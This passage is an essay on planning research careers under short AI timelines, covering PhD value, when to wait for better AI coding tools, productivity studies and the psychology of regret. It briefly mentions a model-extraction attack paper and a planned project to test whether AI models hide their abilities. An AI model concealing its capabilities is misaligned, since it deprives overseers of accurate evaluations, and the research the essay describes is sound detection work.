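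People can also make the opposite mistake and quit because a model can now redo their past work. Suppose a researcher discovers after three years that a new model could reproduce in a month everything she has done so far. If the remaining two years of work are still beyond the model and worth more than the alternative, she should finish the project. She might use the model to redo the early part better.

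Some reasons for finishing a project concern the future, even though they sound like sunk costs. A researcher who abandons a joint project may damage a colleague's career or find it harder to get her next grant. The comparison between finishing and stopping should include a realistic estimate of these harms.

### A PhD or other long training

Researchers invest in training for the later work it makes possible. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, has advised young people against doctorates, arguing that AI moves too fast. "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD," he said, according to Fortune. This treats a risk as a certainty, which is the mistake Ord warns about. But the risk varies a lot with the length of the degree. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a range of three to seven years depending on the country.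 If the risk of being overtaken by AI is constant and adds up to 50% over five years, a student has a 66% chance of finishing a three-year degree before that happens, and a 38% chance of finishing a seven-year one.

She also needs time afterwards to use what she has learned. If that yearly risk continued indefinitely, she could expect about 7.2 more years of useful work. With a four-year PhD, about 3.1 of those years would come during the degree and 4.1 after it. If her work as a student was half as valuable as the job she could have had, the PhD would need to make her about 37% more productive afterwards to break even. If her work as a student was worth nothing, she would need a gain of 74%. In a 40-year career with no risk from AI, a student whose work was half as valuable would need a gain of only 6%. The 37% and 74% figures would be lower on a forecast with a long tail of late dates,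 because she would have more years to use the degree.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks that short timelines make training less valuable but not pointless. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recommends planning over about five or ten years. He estimates that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the time it took after roughly four or five years, so it is worthwhile even for someone with only a five-year horizon.

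His estimate is slightly optimistic. With a 20% gain, she needs five more years of work to make up for the training year. Someone with five years in total would produce 4.8 years' worth of work instead of 5, and would need a 25% gain to break even. With a 50% risk of being overtaken by AI during those five years, she would need 35%. If she plans over ten years at the same yearly risk, 21% is enough, close to Todd's figure. He adds that many people can gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy. That seems plausible for someone changing fields, but less so for someone adding a qualification in a field she already knows.

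Todd also told 80,000 Hours that the best date to aim for depends on a person's career stage. A student's ability to help rises quickly with experience, while the leverage of work on AI falls as the field becomes less neglected. He says the best year for having an impact is where the two curves cross, though strictly it is when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls.

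Todd suggests that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government position might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Tenfold growth over ten years is 26% a year. A 50% risk of being overtaken within five years, at a constant hazard rate, reduces the expected value of waiting by 13% a year. If leverage also fell by 10% a year, the three effects would almost cancel out. A hundredfold gain would clearly justify the wait. But most people who enter government don't reach influential positions, so a graduate should multiply these gains by her own chance of getting there. For an established official whose ability is growing by 5% a year, the same calculation clearly favours acting now, and Todd also advises established people to focus more on short timelines.

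A student doesn't have to commit to a long training all at once. Todd describes fellowships that bring people into work on AI risk for three months, a year or sometimes two, and he recommends reassessing after another year or two. She could use a three-month fellowship to find out whether she is good at research before committing to four years of it. Todd also suggests doing a portfolio project, which Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, describes as a real piece of work to show employers. The project could be useful in itself and would give her evidence about her abilities. Todd warns that many of the jobs are very competitive, and suggests that people who get no offers spend one or two years learning a relevant skill elsewhere, such as in a start-up or in government.

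*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues that direct work is often the better training too. Doctoral projects last months or years, students may see their supervisor only once a week, and they find out whether the work was useful long after finishing it. Companies and non-profits usually give more frequent feedback. Frequent feedback matters for staging because a review date is of little use if the student has learned nothing since the last one. But the essay accepts that having a great mentor matters more than the type of institution, so a student with an excellent supervisor may learn faster than in a mediocre job.

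A PhD can also produce results before it ends. A student who publishes a useful paper in her second year has already had some effect, and she can leave if a better opportunity comes up. She could decide before enrolling that she will look for a job after two years if nobody outside her group has used her work. This plan doesn't suit someone who wants a post that requires a doctorate, because leaving after three years would give her most of the skills but not the qualification. At even odds of being overtaken by AI, she should first check whether the employer would accept something quicker than a PhD.

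## Starting now or waiting for better AI tools

AI may reduce the work a project takes without making the project pointless. A researcher who expects that AI will soon write in a month the software that would take her a year by hand could work on something else until then. The team that planned to label transcripts would have finished sooner by waiting, but waiting doesn't always save time. That depends mostly on whether someone who starts today can switch to better tools later.

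### Spaceships and slow computers

Suppose a crew leaves for a distant star on a voyage of several centuries. If engineers at home keep building faster ships, a crew that leaves 50 years later might arrive first. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when travellers should leave, which he called the wait calculation. He found that, for a given rate of growth in ship speed, one departure date gives the earliest arrival. A faster ship will overtake a crew that leaves sooner, and waiting past that date delays arrival.

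Kennedy's example was a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that if growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the journey will then take 145 years.

Waiting is harder to justify for a short trip. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) discusses lightsails, probes pushed by light, that could reach the Alpha Centauri system 20 years after launch. Probes launched a year later would arrive sooner only if their trip were more than a year shorter, so their speed would have to rise by more than 5% in that year.

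In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, did a similar calculation for astronomers with a fixed budget and a long computation to run. The paper is partly a joke (a footnote gives the writing time as two days), but the mathematics is sound. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a computation would take N months on today's machine and the astronomer waits s months before buying one, then:

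Months until the result = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Any computation that would take less than about 26 months finishes earliest if it starts immediately. For a longer one, the best wait is:

s = 26 × ln(N ÷ 26)

The 26-month figure is 18 ÷ ln 2, the time in which computers become about 2.7 times as fast. A computation that would take 41 months today is best started a year from now, when it will take 26 months on a new machine. It will then finish about three months sooner than if it were started today, and the astronomer will have the first year free.

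In both examples, the people who start early can't use later improvements. Kennedy (2013) points out that the voyagers' technology stays the same once they leave. The astronomers spend their whole budget on one computer. But a researcher writing software can usually switch to a better model on the day it comes out.

### Putting off research code

In a forum post at the start of 2025, an AI safety researcher used the wait calculation to argue for delaying research that needs a lot of engineering. Their New Year's resolution was not to work on a bigger project without a clear reason to do it now. They suggested assuming that total coding time halves every year, so the same work would take a quarter of the engineering time in two years. They therefore recommended that anyone about to start significant technical work explain in writing why it has to happen this year.

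The writer tested the idea on papers they had worked on in 2024. They thought a paper on an attack that extracted part of a commercial language model was well timed, because security flaws should usually be published promptly. They also thought the timing was good for a survey of problems in AI safety, because other researchers were using it as a reference, and for a paper on how models refuse requests, because later work built on it.

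Two papers did worse. One reported a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models. Most of the work went into building the platform, and the models were already out of date, so the writer thought the same study would take less work and be more relevant in 2026. The other proposed ways to check AI forecasters for consistency, before good AI forecasters existed. A quick 15-page paper might have been a better use of time than the 56-page one the team wrote.

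The writer estimates that half of the papers were mistimed, though their comments clearly fault only two of the five. The estimate is also one person's judgement of a few papers, made within about a year of doing the work. The writer acknowledged that the audit left out other ways a paper can lose its impact, such as another group making the same discovery, and that the projects had made them a stronger researcher.

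They didn't recommend putting everything off. They would still do work at once if it:

- deals with a security problem that someone could exploit in the meantime;
- unblocks other research that people are going to do anyway;
- builds skills that will stay useful for a long time;
- reveals something about current AI systems that bears on a debate now under way;
- introduces a new research topic that others could take up.

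The last two take time to have an effect, because other people have to hear about the work and change what they do. The writer thought these two made sense on short timelines only for someone with enough credibility, or a good enough plan, to reach the right audience.

### Four years of engineering

Suppose a project would take four years of engineering with today's tools, and coding time halves every year. If the researcher has to keep the tools she starts with, the formula for the astronomers' computers applies, with a doubling time of one year instead of 18 months. Delaying then makes sense only for tasks longer than 1 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.4 years. She finishes the four-year project soonest if she waits about 1.5 years. The work then takes 1.4 years, and she finishes 2.9 years from now instead of 4.

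If she can upgrade as she goes, her speed after t years is 2^t times today's. By time T, she has done this much work, measured in years at today's speed:

Work done = (2^T − 1) ÷ ln 2

This reaches four years' worth of work when T is about 1.9. She finishes about a year earlier by starting now than she could by waiting for the best time to start and then keeping the same tools throughout.

| Wait before starting | Work needed, fixed tools | Finish, fixed tools | Work needed, upgradable tools | Finish, upgradable tools |
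|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.0 year | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | 1.0 year | 3.0 years | 0.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 3 years | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 0.4 years | 3.4 years |

If a researcher can upgrade her tools during a project, waiting for better ones won't help her finish sooner. If she starts today, she will have the same tools next year as if she had waited, and she will also have done a year's work. The exception is when the early work slows her down later, for example because she has to spend months moving it to a new system.

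But waiting saves effort. If she waits 1.5 years, she finishes about seven months later but spends one year on the project instead of 1.9. This is the stronger part of the forum post's argument, since the post accepts that AI could reorganise old code and that research projects are less locked in than spaceships. It argues that AI safety researchers usually have more ideas than time, so it matters which ones they work on first.

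Suppose she also has a series of interviews to do, which will take 1.5 years however good AI becomes. She finishes both projects in 3.4 years if she does the engineering first, and in 2.5 years if she does the interviews first. In his reply to Vladimir Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic mentioned the same idea of delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort relative to other types of work. The comparison with other work matters because if AI sped up the interviews at the same rate, the order would no longer affect when she finished both.

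Some research projects can't switch to better AI tools once they have started. For example, a study that compares the same AI agent's behaviour over four years can't replace the agent halfway through. The forum post gives the example of training a language model, where a run of several years that began in 2022 would not have produced a better model than a much shorter run that began in 2024. In cases like these, waiting can save calendar time as well as effort.

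### Which work has become cheaper

The post's assumption that coding time halves every year was a guess, and better evidence is now available. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code.

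Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. Some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%.

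The raw increase fits the forum post's assumption fairly well, but the preferred estimate is well short of it. If coding speed grows 1.5-fold a year instead of doubling, the best wait for the four-year task with fixed tools is 1.2 years, and the researcher finishes after about 3.7 years. Waiting saves her four months, compared with 13 under the original assumption. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it was keen on AI and didn't limit how much its developers could use the tools. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

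The gain also grew with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and reached about 1.5 times its original level after three months and twice its original level after nine. The models improved during the same period, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice. If practice accounts for much of the gain, a researcher who puts off all her coding for 18 months will come back to better tools without knowing how to use them well. She would do better to use AI on small jobs while she postpones the big one.

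More code also meant more to check. The number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, which is somewhat reassuring about quality. But a researcher has to know that her results are right, and a mistake in her analysis may never cause the kind of visible failure that leads a company to reverse a change.

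The gains look smaller still when measured by finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

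Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the release figure leaves out any effect of the unsupervised agents, because they can't release software themselves. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not increased.

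Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that a lot of extra code makes up for very little missing human effort. If the human effort stays fixed, even unlimited output from one stage would increase the next stage's output only by this factor:

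Maximum gain = (1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the stage before it produces 1% more. Unlimited code raises the next stage's output by just 26% if θ is 0.5, and slightly more than doubles it if θ is 0.9.

These estimates should make a researcher cautious about waiting if her project is a finished tool that people have to test and adopt. GitHub released its autocomplete tool in June 2022 and its unsupervised agent in May 2025. A 30% gain in releases over those three years is about 9% a year, and at that rate waiting would lead to an earlier finish only for locked projects longer than 11 years. This is a crude extrapolation from older tools, and the pace has probably increased. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that developers sent 80% more batches of code to GitHub in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with average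 annual growth of 15% before that, but it cautions that the increase doesn't establish how much more usable software they produced.

Research differs from commercial software, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

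The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and put together complete papers. The only bug they couldn't fix was in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agents also had AI reviewers assess their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later identified, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents spent less than half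 of their budget for model use.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work and had already answered the questions themselves in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better. For now, this is good evidence that by the summer of 2026, engineering a research paper with AI took very few resources, but people still had to judge which experiments were worth running and what the results meant.

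The researcher therefore gains less from waiting than the four-year example suggests. If only half of the four years is engineering and the other half takes as long as ever, the best wait with fixed tools is just under six months, and it brings the finish forward by one month. Engineering may be more than half of some projects. When Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers about automation, their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning took little time compared with coding and debugging. But as engineering gets faster, waiting saves less time. Once engineering takes two months of a two-year project, waiting another year saves one month of work.

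Theory could follow the same course. David Demitri Africa tentatively estimated that automation of well-defined mathematical work might lag behind that of experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months. He based this partly on the best models solving about half of the problems in FrontierMath's easier levels. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest level suggests that the lag has shrunk. A researcher who put off her coding last year to work on the proofs herself may now have reason to reconsider that order.

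### The risk of waiting too long

Waiting saves effort, but a project that finishes later is more likely to be too late. The four-year task with upgradable tools finishes after 1.9 years if the researcher starts now and after 2.5 if she waits 1.5 years. At the constant risk that adds up to 50% over five years, her chance of finishing in time falls from 77% to 71%. She should wait only if:

Years of work saved × value of a year elsewhere > fall in the chance of being in time × value of the project

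If the project is worth 100, the chance she loses by waiting is worth about 5.8. Waiting also saves her 0.93 years of work, which she can spend on the safe alternative at 8 a year, for a gain of 7.4, so she should wait. But the margin is small. If the project were worth more than about 128, or the five-year risk were 80% instead of 50%, she should start at once.

There is no such conflict if she has to keep the tools she starts with. Waiting 1.5 years then lets her finish 2.9 years from now instead of 4, which raises her chance of finishing in time from 57% to 67%.

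The calculation treats the speed of the tools and the date of the deadline as unrelated, but faster AI progress both improves the tools and brings the deadline closer. Waiting therefore saves the most work when it is also riskiest. Suppose coding time falls by three-quarters every year and the window for influence closes in two years. If she starts now, she finishes after 1.4 years. If she waits 1.5 years, the work takes less than five months, but she finishes only six weeks before the window closes, and an ordinary delay in peer review would make her late.

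Progress could also be slower than she expects. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same advice as Gottbrath and colleagues about when to run a long computation, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the researcher waits 1.5 years and the tools don't improve, she finishes her four-year task after 5.5 years. Kennedy, quoted on the interstellar travel website Centauri Dreams, similarly concluded that voyagers would be wrong to delay in the hope of an unexpected breakthrough that beat the known rate of growth. A researcher can reasonably plan around the improvement she has measured in her own work over the past year, but she shouldn't put off starting a project because a company says its next model will do all of it.

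Better tools also take time to put to use. The forum comment *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, which he called quite optimistic. AI safety researchers might get one year with AI that triples their speed and another with AI that makes them ten times as fast, but lose half the benefit to integration delays and other difficulties. That would leave about six extra years' worth of work. The comment concludes that researchers should build infrastructure and gain experience now, so they lose less of the benefit later.

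It also suggests writing a proposal for a big engineering project and then turning to smaller ones. In its example, a researcher could complete ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two more, instead of spending seven months on the big one alone. This would require six months of AI progress to cut the big project from seven months to two, which is much faster than the forum post's rate of halving every year. At that rate, the big project would still take nearly five months if the tools didn't improve further, and the researcher would finish everything after about 11 months. The ten small projects might still be worth the four extra months, but not if somebody needed the big one by month eight.

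One reader of the forum post thought it implied preparing for a final sprint on safety, just before AI became too powerful to control, but worried that people might miss the best moment without realising it. That worry seems right for work whose deadline could arrive without warning. A sprint also needs people who already know what they want to build and companies that have already agreed to use it, and a better coding agent can't supply either once the sprint begins.

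### Sorting a project into now and later

A researcher rarely has to delay a whole project. She can divide it into parts and ask about each one:

- Would she lose something by waiting that she couldn't get back, such as access to a model or a chance to influence a vote?
- Is another part of the project, or another person, waiting for it?
- Does it depend on judgement, or on other people's time, more than on engineering?
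- Could it show that the rest of the project isn't worth doing?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, she should usually do that part now. If all the answers are no and she couldn't upgrade her tools midway, waiting may get the part done sooner. If all the answers are no but she could upgrade midway, she should delay the part only when the time saved is worth more to her than the lost chance of finishing in time. A researcher with nothing else useful to do should start now.

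For the test of whether a model is hiding its abilities, the parts might sort like this:

| Part of the project | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collect transcripts from today's models | Now | Developers may withdraw the models |
| Decide what counts as hiding an ability, and what evidence would count against the method | Now | This depends on judgement |
| Try the method on a model that another team has trained to conceal its abilities | Now | If it fails, she can drop the rest |
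| Ask companies what they would need before adopting the test | Now | Their decisions take months, whatever tools she has |
| Build software to run the test on many models | Later | This is mostly engineering, and she can check whether it works |
| Repeat the experiments on dozens of models | Later | Agents can do most of the work, and newer models will be more relevant |

She should set a latest starting date for each part she puts off. If the large experiments have to begin in January 2028, and the software would take six months with the tools she has today, she should start it by July 2027 even if the tools haven't improved. Until then, she could give the newest agent a small piece of the job every few months and start early if the agent does well.

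## Anticipated regret and the fear of being a chump

A researcher can set a starting date for her project and still put it off when the day comes because she dreads finding out in three years that she has wasted her time. This is anticipated regret, which a person feels while making a choice because she expects to regret it if it turns out badly. It can distort the researcher's decision, but it can also alert her to a downside that her calculations left out.

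### Why wasted years are easier to picture

A researcher can easily imagine wasting five years, because she knows what her office looks like, how long a chapter takes and which colleagues told her not to bother. When Ord imagined AI overtaking his next book, he could say what stage the publisher would have reached.

The loss from never starting is much harder to picture. Suppose the treaty designer writes briefings for five years instead, AI progress turns out to be slow, and in 2034 negotiators give up on an agreement because nobody knows how to check compliance. Nobody will tell her that her design would have saved the talks. She will look back on five years of useful briefings, and the people a treaty would have protected won't know that they lost anything.

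Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, quote the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's explanation that people find it easier to imagine not having done something they did than having done something they didn't. An author whose book came out too late only has to imagine her life without it, while an author who never wrote the book has to imagine the book, its readers and what they did after reading it.

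### Counting regret on both sides

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a rule for choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available outcome is smallest. "Regret" here means the loss of value, whatever the person feels about it.

Suppose the five-year project is worth 100 if it pays off in time and 0 if AI overtakes it, while five years of short work is worth 40 for certain. If the researcher chooses the long project and AI overtakes it, she gets 0 when she could have had 40, so her regret is 40. If she chooses the short work and AI arrives too late to overtake the long project, she gets 40 when she could have had 100, so her regret is 60. Minimax regret therefore favours the long project, as does expected value, by 50 to 40 at even odds.

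Ord criticises people for choosing plans that minimise regret instead of maximising impact. But in this example, someone who minimised her largest regret would choose the long project. If she rejects it because she might feel like a chump, she is counting only the regret of 40 she would feel if AI overtook the project, and ignoring the regret of 60 she would feel if she passed it up and AI didn't overtake it.

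Now suppose the long project is worth only 60 and has a 30% chance of being overtaken. Its expected value is 42, slightly more than the short work's 40. The largest regret from choosing it is still 40, but the largest regret from choosing the short work is now only 20, so minimax regret favours the short work.

| Choice | Value if AI overtakes the long project | Value if it doesn't | Largest regret |
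|---|---|---|---|
| Long project worth 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Short work instead | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Long project worth 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Short work instead | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Although she has counted regret on both sides this time, the rule still gives a different answer from expected value because it doesn't take probabilities into account. Following it, she would still choose the short work if the risk were 1% and the long project's expected value were 59.4. She would also pursue the project worth 100 at a 90% risk, when its expected value is 10.

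Minimax regret is meant for people who can't assign probabilities at all. Experts disagree widely about AI progress, but a researcher who can't decide whether her risk of being overtaken is 30% or 60% still knows a good deal, and she would ignore that knowledge if she used this rule.

The rule's result can also depend on options she would never take. Suppose she has a third plan, worth 90 if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise. If she chooses the long project, worth 100, and AI overtakes it, her regret is now 90, because she could have chosen the third plan. The largest regret from the short work is still 60, and the largest from the third plan is 100. Minimax regret now favours the short work, although the values of the two original options haven't changed.

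### Regret theory

A person can care about regret without ignoring probabilities. David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in *Regret Theory* (1982), separately proposed that when people make a choice, they expect to feel regret if the alternative would have done better and to rejoice if it would have done worse. In both theories, people weight each feeling by its probability.

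For the long project and the short work, a version of Loomes and Sugden's rule is to choose the long project if:

(1 − p) × Q(advantage if it is in time) > p × Q(loss if it is too late)

The function Q turns a difference in value into a weight in the decision. If Q returns the difference unchanged, the rule gives the same answer as expected value. Regret theory usually assumes that large differences get disproportionately large weights. For illustration, let Q square the difference.

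The project worth 100 beats the short work by 60 if it is finished in time and falls short of it by 40 if it isn't. At even odds, the weighted squares are 0.5 × 60² = 1,800 for the long project and 0.5 × 40² = 800 against it, so the researcher still chooses it. The project worth 60 beats the short work by only 20. At a 30% risk of being overtaken, the weighted squares are 0.7 × 20² = 280 for the project and 0.3 × 40² = 480 against it, so she chooses the short work.

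The table gives the highest risk at which each way of choosing still favours the long project.

| Way of choosing | Project worth 100 | Project worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 60% | 33% |
| Regret theory with squared differences | 69% | 20% |
| Minimax regret | Anything short of certainty | No risk at all |
| Counting only the regret of wasted years | No risk at all | No risk at all |

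A researcher who fears regret can therefore make two errors. She can consider only the regret of being overtaken and ignore the regret of missing a project's benefits, which leads her to reject any long project that carries a risk. Or she can consider both regrets but let them replace expected value, which can make her too cautious or too bold. Imagining the missed benefits corrects only the first error. To avoid the second, she has to weigh the outcomes by their probabilities.

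### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, even though most would agree that a good decision can turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 for an inexcusable mistake to 3 for a clearly correct choice. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to a patient's life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

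Across all the matched cases, the students rated decisions that succeeded 0.70 points higher than those that failed. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation test online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. It was 0.64 standard deviations even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

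Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the choice between a long project and a safe one. They asked 40 students to rate a man's choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. The gamble is worth $240 on average and has a 1 in 5 chance of failure, the same as Ord gave his book. The students rated the man's decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

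Participants rated a man who took the $200 instead of gambling at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. They rated a man who played safe and missed the $300 slightly higher than one who gambled and won it. Across all the gambles in the experiment, a bad result lowered the rating by 9.9 points on average, while learning that the rejected gamble would have won lowered it by 5.0.

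The students could read the forgone result on the page, but they still gave it only about half as much weight as a result that had happened. A researcher who has to imagine the forgone result may well give it even less.

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes justified, however. Baron and Hershey point out that when people don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. If AI overtakes a project and nobody recorded how likely that had seemed, colleagues can reasonably wonder whether the researcher ignored the warnings.

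People may also expect this kind of judgement and work less hard as a result. Lewis and Simmons (2019) found, against their own prediction, that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They suggest that people judge their effort in advance by the outcome they expect. On this account, a researcher would work harder to raise her chance of finishing in time from 85% to 95% than from 45% to 55%, even though each adds 10 to the expected value of a project worth 100.

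### What she expects to find out

Zeelenberg's *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making* argues that people's regret after a decision depends largely on whether they know how the options they rejected would have turned out. *Consequences of regret aversion* (Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues, 1996) tested whether people allow for this when they choose. Participants chose between a risky gamble and a safer one, knowing they would see the result of their choice. The experimenters varied whether participants would also see the result of the gamble they rejected.

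People were more likely to choose the risky gamble if they expected to see its result whichever gamble they chose, and the same was true of the safer gamble. These participants took more risk when they might regret playing safe, whereas earlier research had suggested that anticipated regret only made people cautious.

*Consequences of Regret Aversion 2* (Zeelenberg and Beattie, 1997) found that expected feedback also affected decisions about investments and in a bargaining game. Inman and Zeelenberg found the same among consumers, and the effect was stronger when switching to another option cost more. If this carries over to research, expected feedback should matter more for a five-year commitment than for a choice between two weekend projects.

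A researcher choosing between a book and a series of papers will learn more about whether she chose well if she writes the book. She will find out whether AI overtook it, and she will have a fair idea of what the papers would have been worth because she has written papers before. If she writes the papers and AI turns out to be slow, she will know that the book would have been in time, but she will never learn whether it would have been any good. She may lean towards the papers partly because she would never see what she had given up.

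That ignorance may not protect her from regret in the long run. Sanchez (2022), in *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret*, describes work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede, who found that people may feel less regret when they can see what they gave up than when they can't. This is compatible with Zeelenberg's results, which concern the moment of choosing. A researcher could easily dismiss the unwritten book today and imagine in ten years that it would have been a masterpiece.

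### Regretting what one did and what one didn't do

Research on life's larger regrets seems at first to favour starting the project. When Gilovich and Medvec telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and asked what they regretted more in their own lives, 75% chose the things they hadn't done. An experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky points the other way. In it, Mr Paul considers switching his shares but doesn't, while Mr George switches his, and each ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had done the opposite. Of the respondents, 92% expected George to feel more regret.

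Gilovich and Medvec also asked 77 people, including retired professors and nursing-home residents, to describe their biggest regrets. Of the 213 regrets, 11 were about never pursuing an interest and none were about wasting time on one, even though some people had long since given up hobbies they once pursued.

This is encouraging, but a hobby is usually enjoyable whether or not it leads to anything. Career regrets are a closer match for a research project. Seven people regretted a missed career opportunity or too little effort, and three regretted a bad career decision or wasted effort. Those numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

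To explain both results, Gilovich and Medvec proposed that people regret their actions more at first and their inactions more later. They asked 32 people to think of their biggest regrets of each kind. Looking back over the past week, 53% regretted an action more, but 84% regretted an inaction more when looking back over their lives.

That last figure hasn't held up well. Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies in 2022 (with 988 people, according to Silicon Canals). *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, describes the result as mixed. Three of the studies showed a weaker pattern, and the one about people's own recent and lifelong regrets didn't show it.

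Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, then used 2,600 responses from visitors to a science museum in Chicago. Of those asked about the past few days, 58% regretted something they had done more than something they hadn't. Of those asked about their whole lives, 51% did. Regrets about inaction were more common over a lifetime than over a few days, but they still didn't outnumber regrets about action. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that many of the visitors may have been young and so had less time to regret what they hadn't done.

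Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, asked people about their greatest lifetime regrets, which dated from about 22 years earlier on average. Only 54% were about things people had not done. Regrets about action and inaction may also feel different. Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, in *Varieties of regret*, found that regretted actions mostly led to "hot" emotions such as anger, whereas regretted inactions led to wistfulness or despair. Before that study, Kahneman had argued that long-term regrets about inaction were mostly wistful and not very troubling.

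The studies indicate that regret about an action tends to weaken over time relative to regret about an inaction. This is more modest than the popular claim that people regret only what they didn't do, which a researcher shouldn't rely on. If she imagines how she will feel on the day she learns that AI has overtaken her book, she is probably imagining her regret at its worst.

Even this applies only loosely to her choice, because writing papers instead of a book isn't inaction. She might look back on the book as something she didn't do, or she might just remember five productive years.

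### Being cheated and being unlucky

"Chump" suggests more than regret, because a chump has usually fallen for something. Kathleen Vohs, Roy Baumeister and Jason Chin reviewed research on this experience in *Feeling Duped* (2007) and named the fear of it "sugrophobia". They write that people feel duped when they cooperate with someone, believe that person took advantage of them, and partly blame themselves for letting it happen. The fear can protect people from fraud, but can also put them off deals that would benefit them.

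When AI overtakes a project, usually nobody has cheated the researcher. Her funder paid her and her publisher kept to the contract. She may instead feel embarrassed when she thinks of colleagues who told her that AI timelines were short, and that embarrassment could do some harm to her reputation.

Sometimes the fear of being cheated is reasonable. A company might encourage the researcher to build her test for hidden abilities because the association makes it look responsible, without intending to use the test. She can guard against that by asking the company to commit staff or data at the start. This risk comes from dealing with that company, so she should estimate it separately from the chance that AI overtakes her.

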